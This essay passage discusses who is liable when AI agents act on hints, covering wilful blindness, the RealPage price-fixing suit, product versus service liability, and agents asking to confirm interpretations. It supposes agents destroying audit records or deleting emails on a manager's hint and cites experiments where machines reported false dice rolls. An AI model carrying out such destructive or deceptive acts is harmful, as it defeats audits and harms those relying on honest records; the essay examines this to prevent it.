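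Some people arrange not to find out what is done for them, rather than hinting at a particular act. American lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that it requires someone to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. If the manager told the agent to make sure the audit found no problems, suspected that it would destroy records, and switched off its activity reports, she couldn't use her ignorance as a defence. Carelessness isn't enough, so a user who never thought about how the agent would meet a target isn't wilfully blind. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

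When an agent does harm on a vague instruction, its user and developer can each blame the other. A manager might say she never asked for a deletion, and the developer might say its product was only trying to help her. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024, alleging unlawful price-fixing. A landlord could use such a product without asking anyone to fix prices.

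Gabison and Xian explain why developers and users both resist liability. Developers can't foresee everything that users will do with an agent, and users often can't detect or repair its faults. If courts classify an agent as a product, the developer may be strictly liable for defects, however careful it was. If they classify it as a service, they would ask who failed to take reasonable care, and the user might answer for the agent as an employer answers for an employee. Gabison and Xian think users and developers should divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have settled who is liable by default.

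A common economic argument puts liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the manager's case, the developer could have required confirmation before the agent permanently deleted anything. But if she hinted on purpose, she could have prevented the harm at no cost by not hinting, and it would be strange to make the developer pay because its product acted on what she meant. The choice also matters more than it did in 1170, when people could blame the knights as well as the king, because nobody can punish an AI agent. If its user and developer both escape liability, nobody answers for the harm.

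### Agents that are good at taking hints

As models get better at working out what people mean, it may become easier to get wrongdoing done by hinting. A human subordinate can miss a hint or pretend to, but an agent that has read the manager's email might catch one too faint for any outsider to notice. In the bribery model, this is like a corrupt officer acting when he is only 60% certain instead of 80%. The speaker can be vaguer and still get what they want, so the record looks more innocent. If the agent also seldom refuses, the user has no reluctant colleague to protect them from their own worst impulses.

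An agent that can recognise a hint can also say how it interprets the hint and ask if that is right. It might reply, "Do you want me to permanently delete the 212 emails about the Leeds contract? The auditors may need them." After that, neither side can pretend not to know what the hint might mean. If the manager wanted a summary, she can easily say so. If she wanted the emails deleted, hinting hasn't helped her, because she must now order the deletion on the record or give it up.

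For this to work, the agent mustn't accept another hint as an answer. If the manager replies "I trust your judgement", it should leave the emails alone. Its question should also say plainly that the emails will be deleted, since users approve many requests without much thought, and a click on "Proceed with tidying?" would prove very little. A clear yes shows only who asked for the deletion, so an agent that suspects the emails are evidence should refuse even after the manager confirms. If it is already certain to refuse, it doesn't need to ask.

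An agent that states its interpretation can harm an innocent user. If it writes in its log that the manager seems to want evidence destroyed, an investigator may treat that guess as a finding, especially since people who hear about a hint second-hand seem to be more certain of it. The agent can reduce this risk by asking about the action without speculating about motives. The log should include the user's answer next to the question.

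Köbis and colleagues didn't test this remedy, since their agents couldn't consult the person who wrote the instructions before reporting the rolls. An experiment could let the agent ask, "Do you want me to report numbers that differ from the rolls?" and count how many people still said yes. Perhaps few would, since 5% cheated when they reported the rolls themselves. But a quarter of those who wrote a machine's rules put false numbers in them, so the share could be larger.
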